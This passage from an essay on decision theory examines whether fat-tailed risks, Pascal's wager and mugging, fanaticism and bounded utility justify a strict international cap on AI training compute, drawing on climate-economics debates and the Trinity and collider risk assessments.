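Adding b as a constant slightly oversimplifies, because humanity can go extinct only once. If the two dangers are independent, the probability of catastrophe is b + (1 − b) × p(d), because the cap helps only in futures that escape the background risk. A 5% background risk loosens the best cap only from 4.8 steps to 4.7, and a 50% risk loosens it to 3.6. With D at a million, a total ban remains optimal even at a 50% background risk.

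Some of what looks like a fat tail may be background risk. Suppose the fat-tailed formula holds down to 10^20 FLOP, where the probability is 0.2%, and a stricter cap doesn't lower it further, perhaps because the remaining danger comes from models already trained. If D is a million, the best cap is then 10^20 FLOP instead of a total ban. The best cap would be the same if all runs below 10^20 FLOP were perfectly safe. The two assumptions differ about how much danger remains, but under both, a stricter cap has no further benefit.

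Millner replies that climate policy does change the tail. In his version, the probability density of a warming of T degrees falls as T^(−g), where g rises with spending on emissions cuts, and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The expected benefit of a further cut is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Nordhaus's own climate-economy model, DICE, sets both γ and η at 2. With that γ and a widely used distribution for climate sensitivity, which has a g of 2, the benefit is finite only if η is below 1.5. With the steeper damages that Weitzman prefers, where γ is about 6.7, η would have to be below 1.15. The benefit can therefore still be infinite even when the model includes a policy variable.

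Millner also explains a physical objection to this, which is that a very high climate sensitivity takes a very long time to produce its full warming. In a simple model he uses, the warming after t years can never exceed a fixed multiple of the square root of t, however high the sensitivity. He doubts that this removes the problem, because consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. The usual damage formulas, by contrast, leave some consumption at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil.

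A compute cap resembles Millner's case more than the asteroid, because its purpose is to change the probability of catastrophe. Nordhaus's argument removes only the background part of that probability. The risk that keeps falling slowly as the cap tightens stays in the calculation, and that risk produces the ban.

### Putting a bound on marginal utility

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to letting marginal utility become infinite as consumption falls to zero. Zero consumption usually means death, and people put a large but finite value on avoiding death. He suggests capping marginal utility at something like the value of a statistical life, or at a multiple of it if future generations would be lost too. Expected marginal utility is then finite however fat the tail is.

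Pindyck's example compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century. Both give roughly a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. Consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is warming in °C, so 10°C of warming reduces it by 91%. With η at 2 and no bound on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility instead stays constant below some level of consumption, his formulas give the following values.

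| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of today's | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

Pindyck emphasises the top of this range, where the thin tail justifies more spending on the climate than the fat one. This is because his thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely, with a 22% chance of at least 3°C, compared with 16% under the fat-tailed one. He concludes that whether the tail is fat or thin is a poor guide to policy, and that the size of the damage matters just as much.

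The bottom rows support Weitzman's earlier objection to this kind of repair. In a passage that Millner quotes, he wrote that a bound merely replaces infinity with "an arbitrarily large but finite number". Moving from Weitzman's limit of 1% of present consumption to his stricter limit of 0.1% multiplies the fat-tailed value almost fivefold and leaves the thin-tailed value unchanged.

The answer can depend on the bound even without a fat tail. In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick treats every change in consumption between some worst loss and a 50% gain as equally likely, and discounts over two centuries. A sure unit of future consumption is then worth 0.9% of a unit today if the worst loss is 25%, and 13.3% if it is 95%, which he considers as catastrophic as anyone could imagine. He takes this as evidence that the theorem's result is a special case, but the values are modest because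 he stops at 95%. His formula gives 67% for a worst loss of 99%, and 670% for one of 99.9%.

Millner has a better answer to Weitzman. He replaces the usual utility function with one built on (ν + c/η)^(1−η), which levels off smoothly instead of stopping at a chosen point. Any ν above zero keeps utility and marginal utility finite at zero consumption. He tested it on a very fat-tailed distribution with η at 4. As ν rises from 0.001 to 1, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1 the price hardly changes, so the exact bound matters little there. It is unclear whether people's preferences fall in that range, since Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative.

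Choosing between policies is also easier than putting a price on a risk. Millner cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that if utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, sufficiently improbable events cannot reverse the ranking. This is only partly reassuring, because how improbable the events must be depends on the bound, and if the bound is huge, even very improbable events can determine the ranking.

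Millner also asks whose utility function to use, and shows that society's total utility can be unbounded even if each person's is bounded, provided that the population includes people with ever higher risk aversion. This weakens Nordhaus's argument from how little societies spend on rare disasters, because a few officials set those budgets and the most cautious people are unlikely to be among them.

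In the example model, D already bounds the loss from catastrophe, so adopting Pindyck's proposal would not change the formula. The debate would only shift to how large D is.

### Fat tails in DICE and FUND

DICE computes the emissions cuts over time that maximize total welfare, and the carbon tax needed to achieve them. Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2011), in *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, ran it with an uncertain climate sensitivity. Earlier studies typically drew many possible values and found the best policy for each one separately, as though the planner would know the true value in advance. Their planner instead had to choose a single policy before learning which of 1,000 values, ranging up to 25°C, was correct.

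Hwang and colleagues had to cut off the tail because a computer can handle only a finite range of outcomes. They therefore looked for signs of the theorem by widening the distribution and tracking how the tax responded. If the tax rose at an increasing rate, that would suggest it had no limit. The best initial tax was $28.6 per tonne of carbon without uncertainty. With uncertainty, it rose from about $32 at the smallest variance to $33.5 at the largest, and each increase in variance added less than the one before. Extending the range to 500°C did not change this pattern. They infer that the tax may have an upper limit. This is reasonable but not proven, since a curve can flatten and still rise without limit, as a square root does.

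The damage formula partly explains these modest results. In DICE, even 25°C of warming would leave 36% of output, so consumption never gets near the levels at which marginal utility rises extremely steeply. Hwang and colleagues also tried Weitzman's steeper formula, in which 6°C halves output and 25°C leaves less than 0.01% of it. The best tax was then between about $40 and $60, still far from unlimited, but the flattening had almost disappeared when sensitivity was capped at 25°C. This run is the most relevant to Weitzman's argument, and it gives the weakest evidence that the tax has a limit.

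They also found a numerical version of Nordhaus's undeflectable asteroid. When they set risk aversion above 3, the best tax fell as uncertainty grew. Their explanation is that a terrible future becomes likely and emissions cuts can do little to prevent it, so the planner is better off consuming more in the meantime.

They also point out that very fast emissions cuts could be catastrophic. Ending fossil fuel use within 50 days would cause widespread starvation, because farms and food transport depend on these fuels. An economist could therefore use Weitzman's reasoning to derive an unlimited loss from acting too quickly. The example model excludes this possibility by fixing the cost of a total ban at 26 units.

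*Weitzman meets Nordhaus* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2011) tested a bounded utility function in a simplified DICE with two ten-year periods. It compared a thin-tailed bell curve with a fat-tailed Student-t distribution for the uncertain part of future output. Under the usual utility function, expected welfare does not exist for the Student-t distribution. Under the bounded function, the best share of emissions to cut in the first period was 9.24% without uncertainty. At the highest uncertainty reported, it was 8.59% with the bell curve and 8.61% with the Student-t distribution. The paper concludes, contrary to Weitzman, that the best policy is robust.

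I am cautious about that conclusion because the random shock multiplies output regardless of temperature, and cutting emissions does not thin its tail. The shock therefore works much like a background risk, which Nordhaus's argument already implies should matter little. A fat tail that policy could reduce would be a harder test of the conclusion.

Anthoff and Tol, in *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, used FUND, another model of the climate and the economy. With a risk aversion of 1 and a 1% annual discount on future welfare, the tax with the highest expected welfare was $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010. But they also found evidence that the distribution of welfare has a fat tail. With such a tail, average welfare across model runs may not converge as the number of runs increases, so the $120 may not be a stable optimum. They therefore tried other ways of choosing a tax, including minimax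 regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight.

Anthoff and Tol (2021) later tested for the theorem directly in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimating how fat the tail is for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Two of three widely used models gave no support to the theorem, and the third supported it at low discount rates under most estimation methods. Estimates already published by other researchers gave what the paper calls "qualified support".

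A third model, PAGE, which the British government's Stern Review used, can produce the worst case. Millner reports that in some of Simon Dietz's runs of the model, consumption falls to zero with a climate sensitivity as low as 3°C, close to the central estimate. The modeller then has to choose a minimum level of consumption to keep expected welfare finite, and Weitzman's complaint applies again.

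All these results also depend on whether the planner can change course. Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, found that a planner who expects to learn more about climate sensitivity makes smaller emissions cuts, and that learning makes more difference when the tail has a larger effect. Conte and Kelly describe similar models in which a few decades of temperature records thin the tail considerably, early enough for the planner to correct the policy. Planners could correct a compute cap in this way only if dangerous AI systems show some warning signs before they cause a catastrophe.

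### Finite answers can still be extreme

The numerical studies show that a fat tail does not by itself make a carbon tax grow without limit. They are weaker evidence against Weitzman's claim that the answer depends on the bound, because most of them set bounds on the damage, the temperature or the utility function in advance.

A finite answer can also lead to the same policy as an infinite one. According to Conte and Kelly, eliminating all carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output in a 2017 version of DICE. If people should pay at least that much to avoid the risk, the best policy is zero emissions, whether the true figure is 10% or infinity. Conte and Kelly describe a study by Newbold and Daigneault in which people should pay 10% of consumption a year if consumption cannot fall below 0.5% of its present level, and 99% if it cannot fall below one ten-millionth of that level. Both figures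 lead to zero emissions. In a study by Costello and colleagues, people should pay only 3–5% if warming cannot exceed a limit set between 20°C and 50°C, which is too little to justify zero emissions. With higher damages and risk aversion, the figure is about 10% for a limit of 45°C.

Dethier's point about competing threats applies to all these figures. In Pindyck's example, if each of twelve threats justified spending 10% of output to avoid it, avoiding all twelve would take 120% of output.

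The cap in the example model behaves like the emissions target. The bound on the loss, D, matters a great deal below roughly 100,000, the level at which the fat-tailed version leads to a total ban. Above that level, its exact value no longer matters. Insisting that the loss is finite therefore does little to prevent a near-zero cap. Evidence that tightening the cap beyond some level stops reducing the risk would do much more, because the cap would then go no lower than that level, even with D at a million.

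## Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging applied to AI

Every calculation so far treats extinction as a finite loss. Many people feel that no finite number could be right, since extinction would destroy everything anyone cares about. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, by the philosopher Leben, sets out the argument that seems to follow. Its premises are that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, that the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, and that there is a plausible chance of it. It concludes that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, however large those are.

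If this argument worked, choosing a compute cap would be easy, because a total ban would be justified whatever benefits we lost. Leben finds all three premises credible but does not accept the conclusion. Humanity might also go extinct because it lacked AI, if only a superintelligent system could deal with some other threat. In his view the two infinite losses cancel out, so AI's finite benefits settle the question in its favour.

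An infinite loss supports neither conclusion, because expected loss can no longer rank the options once it contains an infinity.

### An infinite loss makes all caps equal

Leben borrows his argument from Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). Pascal argued that people should wager on God, which means living in a way that leads to belief. If God exists, they gain an infinitely happy afterlife. Let p be the probability that God exists and f the finite value of having wagered on God if God does not exist. The expected value of wagering on God is

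∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞,

however small p is, as long as it is above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value, so Pascal thought the choice was obvious.

*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) develops an objection by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff that works even if all of Pascal's premises are true. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering on God only after rolling a six, or only after winning the lottery. Even someone who ignores the question has some chance of ending up a believer, and that chance times infinity is infinite too. Every action therefore has the same expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer wagering on God.

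Infinite losses work slightly differently, because a total ban that made catastrophe impossible would beat every other cap and every coin toss. But any real ban is a kind of mixed strategy, since there is some probability that somebody breaks it. Many philosophers also think that a rational person gives a probability of exactly zero only to contradictions, and an AI catastrophe under a ban is not a contradiction. The expected loss is then infinite under a total ban, under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and under no cap at all.

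In the thin-tailed version of the example model, the probability of catastrophe is 10% with the cap at 10^26 FLOP and 10^(−27) with a ban, which caps compute at a single operation. The ban makes catastrophe 10^26 times less likely, but if D is infinite, the expected loss is infinite in both cases.

Being fairly sure that the loss is finite doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* points out that the problem also affects anyone who gives Pascal's premises even a tiny probability. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that extinction is infinitely bad, its expected badness is infinite, and all the caps again have the same expected loss. If AI might also bring about something infinitely good, the calculation contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

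This is also why Leben's two extinctions do not cancel. In his version, building AI and not building it both have an expected value of minus infinity, and subtracting one from the other does not give zero. His conclusion needs the two extinctions to be equally likely. If extinction were twice as likely with AI as without it, most people would count that against AI, but both expected values would still be minus infinity.

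Bradley Monton defends Pascal in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, arguing that someone whose coin lands tails is back where they started, so they have the same reason to toss it again and will eventually get heads. This reply requires the person to live long enough. If states tossed a coin every year to decide whether to adopt a cap, a catastrophe could easily come before the first heads.

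### Minimising the probability first

George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, people should choose the one most likely to produce the infinite payoff. For a compute cap, this means choosing the cap with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considering cost only to break ties. Hájek describes a version of this rule that gives every outcome two scores, one for salvation and one for everything else. The second score matters only when the first scores are equal.

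This rule selects the strictest cap, a total ban, in both the fat-tailed and thin-tailed versions of the example model, because the probability keeps falling as the cap is lowered. In the thin-tailed version, the last tenfold step lowers the probability from 10^(−26) to 10^(−27). The rule would require that step even if it cost a billion units instead of one.

Hájek gets almost the same result from surreal numbers, a system in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. If ω is such an infinite number, the expected loss after lowering the cap by d steps is d + ω × p(d). One more step adds 1 to the first term. If the step lowers the probability p(d) by more than an infinitesimal amount, it also takes an infinite amount off the second term, so it is worthwhile. A step that lowers the probability by only 1/ω takes just 1 off the second term, which offsets the 1 added to the first.

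The cap keeps falling until lowering it further would no longer reduce the probability of extinction. All stricter caps tie with that one, and the tie-breaker selects it because it is the cheapest. A ban would lose outright if it raised the probability of extinction from other causes even slightly more than it lowered the probability of extinction from AI.

The rule is hard to accept as a general principle, because it applies to far more than AI. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is unattainable. It can either build a finite utopia or research ways to achieve infinite value. Under the rule, it spends nearly all its resources on the research, even as failure becomes more and more certain. A government that applied the rule to extinction would have to give up any amount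 of health or education for even the smallest reduction in extinction risk.

Hájek finds it ironic that the conclusion that people should wager on God follows from the premises if the reward is finite but large enough, and not if it is infinite, as Pascal assumed. Hájek thinks the finite version still fails, but for a different reason. Similarly, in the example model of caps, a finite D above 4 × 10^26 makes a total ban the best choice even with a thin tail, but an infinite D cannot do this without an additional rule.

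### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described a problem with very large finite numbers in a 2007 blog post and named it Pascal's mugging. In his example, a mugger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he does not get it.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for a larger payment the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting ten times his money back. When the mugger offers 2,000 times instead, Pascal replies that he is much less likely to be paid that much, so the deal is no better.

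The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and he thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

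Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to settle on a probability that stops falling as the mugger promises more. The mugger can then outweigh any doubt by making the promise large enough. The example model has the same weakness, because its probabilities are fixed while D can grow without limit as more future generations are counted.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with claims that are harder to dismiss. Its mugger, who sits in a pub and wants a pint, appeals to plausible facts about how large humanity's future could be and to the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

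Someone who thinks Pascal should pay the mugger accepts fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines this as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. The version for losses is that any sure loss, however great, is better than a tiny chance of a large enough one. Minimising expected loss is fanatical in this sense unless something limits how large the loss can be.

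### A chain of deals

Beckstead and Thomas use a chain of deals to show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% probability of working. Each further trade he offers again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Number of trades | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
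|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, but a person who makes all 50,000 of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles has one of three unattractive features.

It can be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. A reckless person accepts every trade and gives up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous.

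A decision theory can be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.

The ranking can instead be intransitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option to others. It would be awkward for anyone choosing a cap, because a set of caps ranked this way may have no best option.

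The chain works for losses too. It starts with a certain loss of 26 units, which is the loss from a total ban in the example model. Each trade makes the loss ten times worse and 0.1% less likely. If every trade makes matters worse, the certain ban is better than the gamble after 50,000 trades, which has a 1 in 5 × 10^21 chance of losing 26 × 10^50,000 units. A reckless person would therefore ban all AI training to avoid a risk that small. A timid person would at some point accept a catastrophe ten times worse, or even a trillion times worse, to make it 0.1% less likely.

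Choosing a cap is not quite like the devil's trades, because each further tightening removes less risk than the last while the size of the catastrophe, D, stays the same. Someone who keeps tightening the cap as long as each step is worthwhile therefore stops at an ordinary optimum, unless D is already very large. They get the devil's result only if D grows as fast as the remaining risk shrinks.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

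Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks every alternative is worse. He first questions the intuition. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people intuitively treat 1% as zero, their intuitions about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance give little reason to reject fanaticism.

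He then uses a chain of deals much like the devil's, but admits that someone could refuse one of the trades without much embarrassment. His next argument is meant to show that refusing is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose that no prize with a one-in-a-million chance, however large, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some such prize is nevertheless better than saving one life for certain, it stops being better when both options are multiplied by 1,000, even though only the scale has changed. If instead no such prize is better than even the smallest certain benefit, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

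Wilkinson's first result is less damaging than he suggests. Anyone who believes value has an upper limit already thinks scale matters, and expects the ranking to change as the prizes approach that limit. Wilkinson rules this out by assuming that each extra life always adds the same amount of value, which is much of what his opponents deny.

His last two arguments are harder to answer. They concern a person's uncertainty about things they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Suppose someone must choose between a sure gain v and a chance ε of a huge gain V, and the total value of the world also includes this unknown background. If the background is spread very widely, adding v for certain hardly changes the chance that the total exceeds any particular level. Adding V with probability ε can raise that chance by more. With the right background, the long shot is at least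 as likely as the sure gain to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. It is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle so weak that almost every decision theory includes it.

The background distribution needs a fat tail. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails fall as the inverse square, with a scale of at least v/ε, where v is the sure gain and ε is the gamble's chance of paying off. For a sure gain of 1 and a one-in-a-billion chance, the scale must be at least a billion. A bell curve of any width fails because its lower tail falls so fast that, at low enough levels, the sure gain always helps more than the gamble.

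Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore choose the long shot when they are uncertain about the past in this way, and may refuse it when they aren't. Wilkinson adds a case about the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know less about. Research could settle how well life went there, and the person already knows that they would refuse the long shot whatever the research found. But until they do the research, they must prefer the long shot.

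According to Wilkinson, Christian Tarsney argues that uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe is wide enough to produce this effect for chances as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. If he is right, rejecting fanaticism would make little practical difference to most decisions about a cap.

One serious reply appeals to the usual reason for maximising expected value, that it gives the best average result over many repetitions. Monton objects that people live only once and do not get enough repetitions to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson answers that the world contains countless people making countless choices, so even fanatical gambles eventually succeed. That answer is weak for a compute cap, because there would be one international treaty, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would end the series of choices.

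Beckstead and Thomas offer a deeper objection based on the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever the prize, the winner would rather trade it for a fresh gamble. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible outcomes, which seems impossible. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who accepts fanaticism can construct a similar gamble, even without using expected values.

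They also show that fanaticism about finite values implies fanaticism about infinite ones. Someone who would give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize must also give it up for the same chance of an infinite one. With one more plausible assumption, they must always prefer the higher chance of an infinite prize, whatever else is at stake. A fanatic who admits that extinction might be infinitely bad must therefore put minimising its probability first, and will choose a total ban if each tightening of the cap lowers that probability even slightly.

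Fanaticism may still be true, but its defenders support it mainly by showing that the alternatives are also bad, which is a good reason not to base a policy on it.

### The price of bounded utility

The most common way to avoid fanaticism is to bound utility. For a compute cap, the bound that matters is on losses, so that no catastrophe, however large its D, counts for more than some fixed amount. A finite D is not enough, because someone can always propose a larger one.

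Suppose a loss of x units counts as only x / (1 + x/10,000). Small losses then count almost in full, and no loss counts for more than 10,000. Making only this change to the fat-tailed version of the example model gives the following results.

| Actual loss (D) | Loss as counted | Best cap without a bound | Best cap with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 909 | 4.8 steps down | 4.7 steps down |
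| 10^6 | 9,901 | Total ban | 11.6 steps down |
| 10^9 | almost 10,000 | Total ban | 11.6 steps down |

The bound prevents the total ban by counting a loss of a billion as hardly worse than a loss of a million. Suppose that a collapse from which civilisation could partly recover costs a million units, extinction costs a billion, and the world must choose between a certain collapse and a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of no loss. Under the bound, the collapse counts as 9,901 and the gamble as 9,900, so the gamble ranks as slightly better. Beckstead and Thomas find this willingness to take risks among terrible outcomes especially implausible. They also doubt that badness has a limit, since another year of suffering does not seem to matter less because there have already been many.

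A second drawback is that the best cap depends on events that no cap can change. Suppose that ancient Egypt suffered a million units of loss, and that the bound applies to all losses in history. The world is then already close to the bound, so one further unit counts as only about 0.0001. A new catastrophe with a loss of a million units counts as about 49, roughly 500,000 times as much. Without the ancient loss, the ratio was 9,901. The ancient loss therefore moves the best cap from 11.6 steps down to a total ban. Counting only the losses that a decision can affect would prevent this, but states with different amounts of influence might then disagree about which of two outcomes was worse, even if they had the same values.

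A theory that bounds utility can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world's value is already near the upper bound, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Helping just a few people adds much more if the past was terrible. The theory can therefore recommend a small benefit to a few people that depends on an unlikely conspiracy theory being true.

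People who are unsure whether losses are bounded may still not escape fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and respects any agreement among the theories they find possible, even slight belief in an unbounded theory makes their choices reckless. In the example model, suppose someone is 99.99% sure that D should be 1,000 and gives the other 0.01% to a D of a billion. The average is about 101,000, which is just enough for a total ban in the fat-tailed version. They could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but they would then ignore all the others.

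Another way out is to ignore very small probabilities, but this has its own problems. Choosing 10,000 as the bound on losses also determined the compute cap, so a bound is not the harmless technical fix it can seem in economics.

### Whether a compute cap is a Pascalian bet

Many AI researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or more, far above the one in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger keeps his promise. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss every argument for a cap as Pascalian.

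But whether a precaution is a long shot depends on the probability that it makes a difference, not on the probability of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a precaution lowers it by one part in a quadrillion, the precaution is still a long shot. Adding a background risk that the cap does not affect makes the cap less useful. If humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct whatever the cap is, the first tenfold step in the fat-tailed version prevents catastrophe in only about 1 case in 1,300, compared with 1 in 13 without the background risk.

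For the states choosing a cap together, one further step makes a difference equal to the marginal risk reduction. The table lists this reduction for several steps in the example model, without background risk.

| Tenfold step | Cap after the step (FLOP) | Risk removed, thin tail | Risk removed, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10^25 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 |
| 3rd | 10^23 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 210 |
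| 5th | 10^21 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 820 |
| 10th | 10^16 | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 5,800 |
| 26th | 1 | 1 in 10^26 | 1 in 93,000 |

Because each step costs 1 unit, the number after "1 in" is also the value of D above which the step is worthwhile. The first step is worthwhile if a catastrophe costs more than 11 or 13 units, which is less than two months of world output if a unit is 1% of a year's output. The first step can therefore be justified without counting future generations or accepting fanaticism.

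These figures assume that the treaty works. If it had only a 20% chance of being adopted and obeyed, the first step would still remove a risk of about 1 in 55 or 1 in 67. A single campaigner has a much smaller chance of changing the outcome, but so do most people in any large political decision.

Later steps in the thin-tailed version soon become Pascalian. The fifteenth removes a risk of about one in a quadrillion. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, uses these exact odds as an example of when it would be naive to insist that preventing extinction must still come before everything else. His reason is that all the views about tiny probabilities are so controversial. People who reject fanaticism can reasonably stop well before this point, and so can people who accept it if D has any ordinary value.

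The fat-tailed version is the one that leads to a total ban at moderate values of D, and the charge of fanaticism mostly fails against it. Even the last step, lowering the cap from ten operations to one, removes a risk of 1 in 93,000. People routinely take precautions against risks of that size, and Kokotajlo warns that it is hard to find a principle for dismissing small chances of preventing extinction that wouldn't also apply to seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. If the 1 in 93,000 were a measured risk of extinction, spending 1% of a year's output to remove it would seem sensible.

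Nobody has measured it. Suppose that the fat-tailed formula has a one-in-a-million chance of being right about such low caps, and that the last step does nothing if the formula is wrong. The step then removes a risk of 1 in 93 billion, and is worthwhile only if D exceeds 93 billion. An advocate of the ban could still defend it by counting more future generations until D was large enough. The argument would then be a Pascal's mugging, because the advocate could answer any doubt about the formula by raising the stakes.

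## The first atomic test and the particle colliders

Planners can block an argument that keeps raising the stakes by setting a probability floor, or de minimis threshold, and ignoring any catastrophe less likely than that, however bad it would be. Before the first atomic test in 1945, and again before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008, physicists had to consider how small a chance of catastrophe was small enough.

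### Whether the atmosphere would burn

In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough to start fusion, the heat might keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who worked through the problem at the time and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

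Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the test, although Bethe says the physicists had settled the matter before the test. The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a region of hot air with the rate at which electrons radiate energy away. The radiation escapes because air is transparent, and the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where the three lacked a measurement, they chose a value that made the reaction more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched at high energy would react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that size a further effect drains energy from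 the electrons.

The report gives no numerical probability. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report also mentions a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

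### Compton's three in a million

The number usually quoted for this risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Kent's account of the article, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit. Horgan gives "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

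Nobody has found a calculation that produces either figure, and Kent sees no way to derive one from the Los Alamos report. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Kent replies that Compton never corrected an article that showed him gambling with humanity's future, and infers that Compton probably said what Buck reported.

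The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger, and it is weak evidence that anyone applied such a limit in 1945. At most it shows what Compton later thought was acceptable in a war against the Nazis, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Some recent proposals for limiting AI risk still use it.

If Compton did use the limit, it was both a risk ceiling and a floor. Any higher probability would have stopped the test whatever the benefits, and any lower probability would have been ignored.

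### Cosmic rays as a record of past experiments

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, does the same with protons and lead nuclei at higher energies. People feared three kinds of disaster. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it converted the planet.

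According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the strangelet scare seems to have started with the physicist Frank Wilczek, who was trying to calm fears about black holes. Wilczek then helped write Brookhaven's safety review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that established physics ruled out all three disasters. They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory, and found it in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years.

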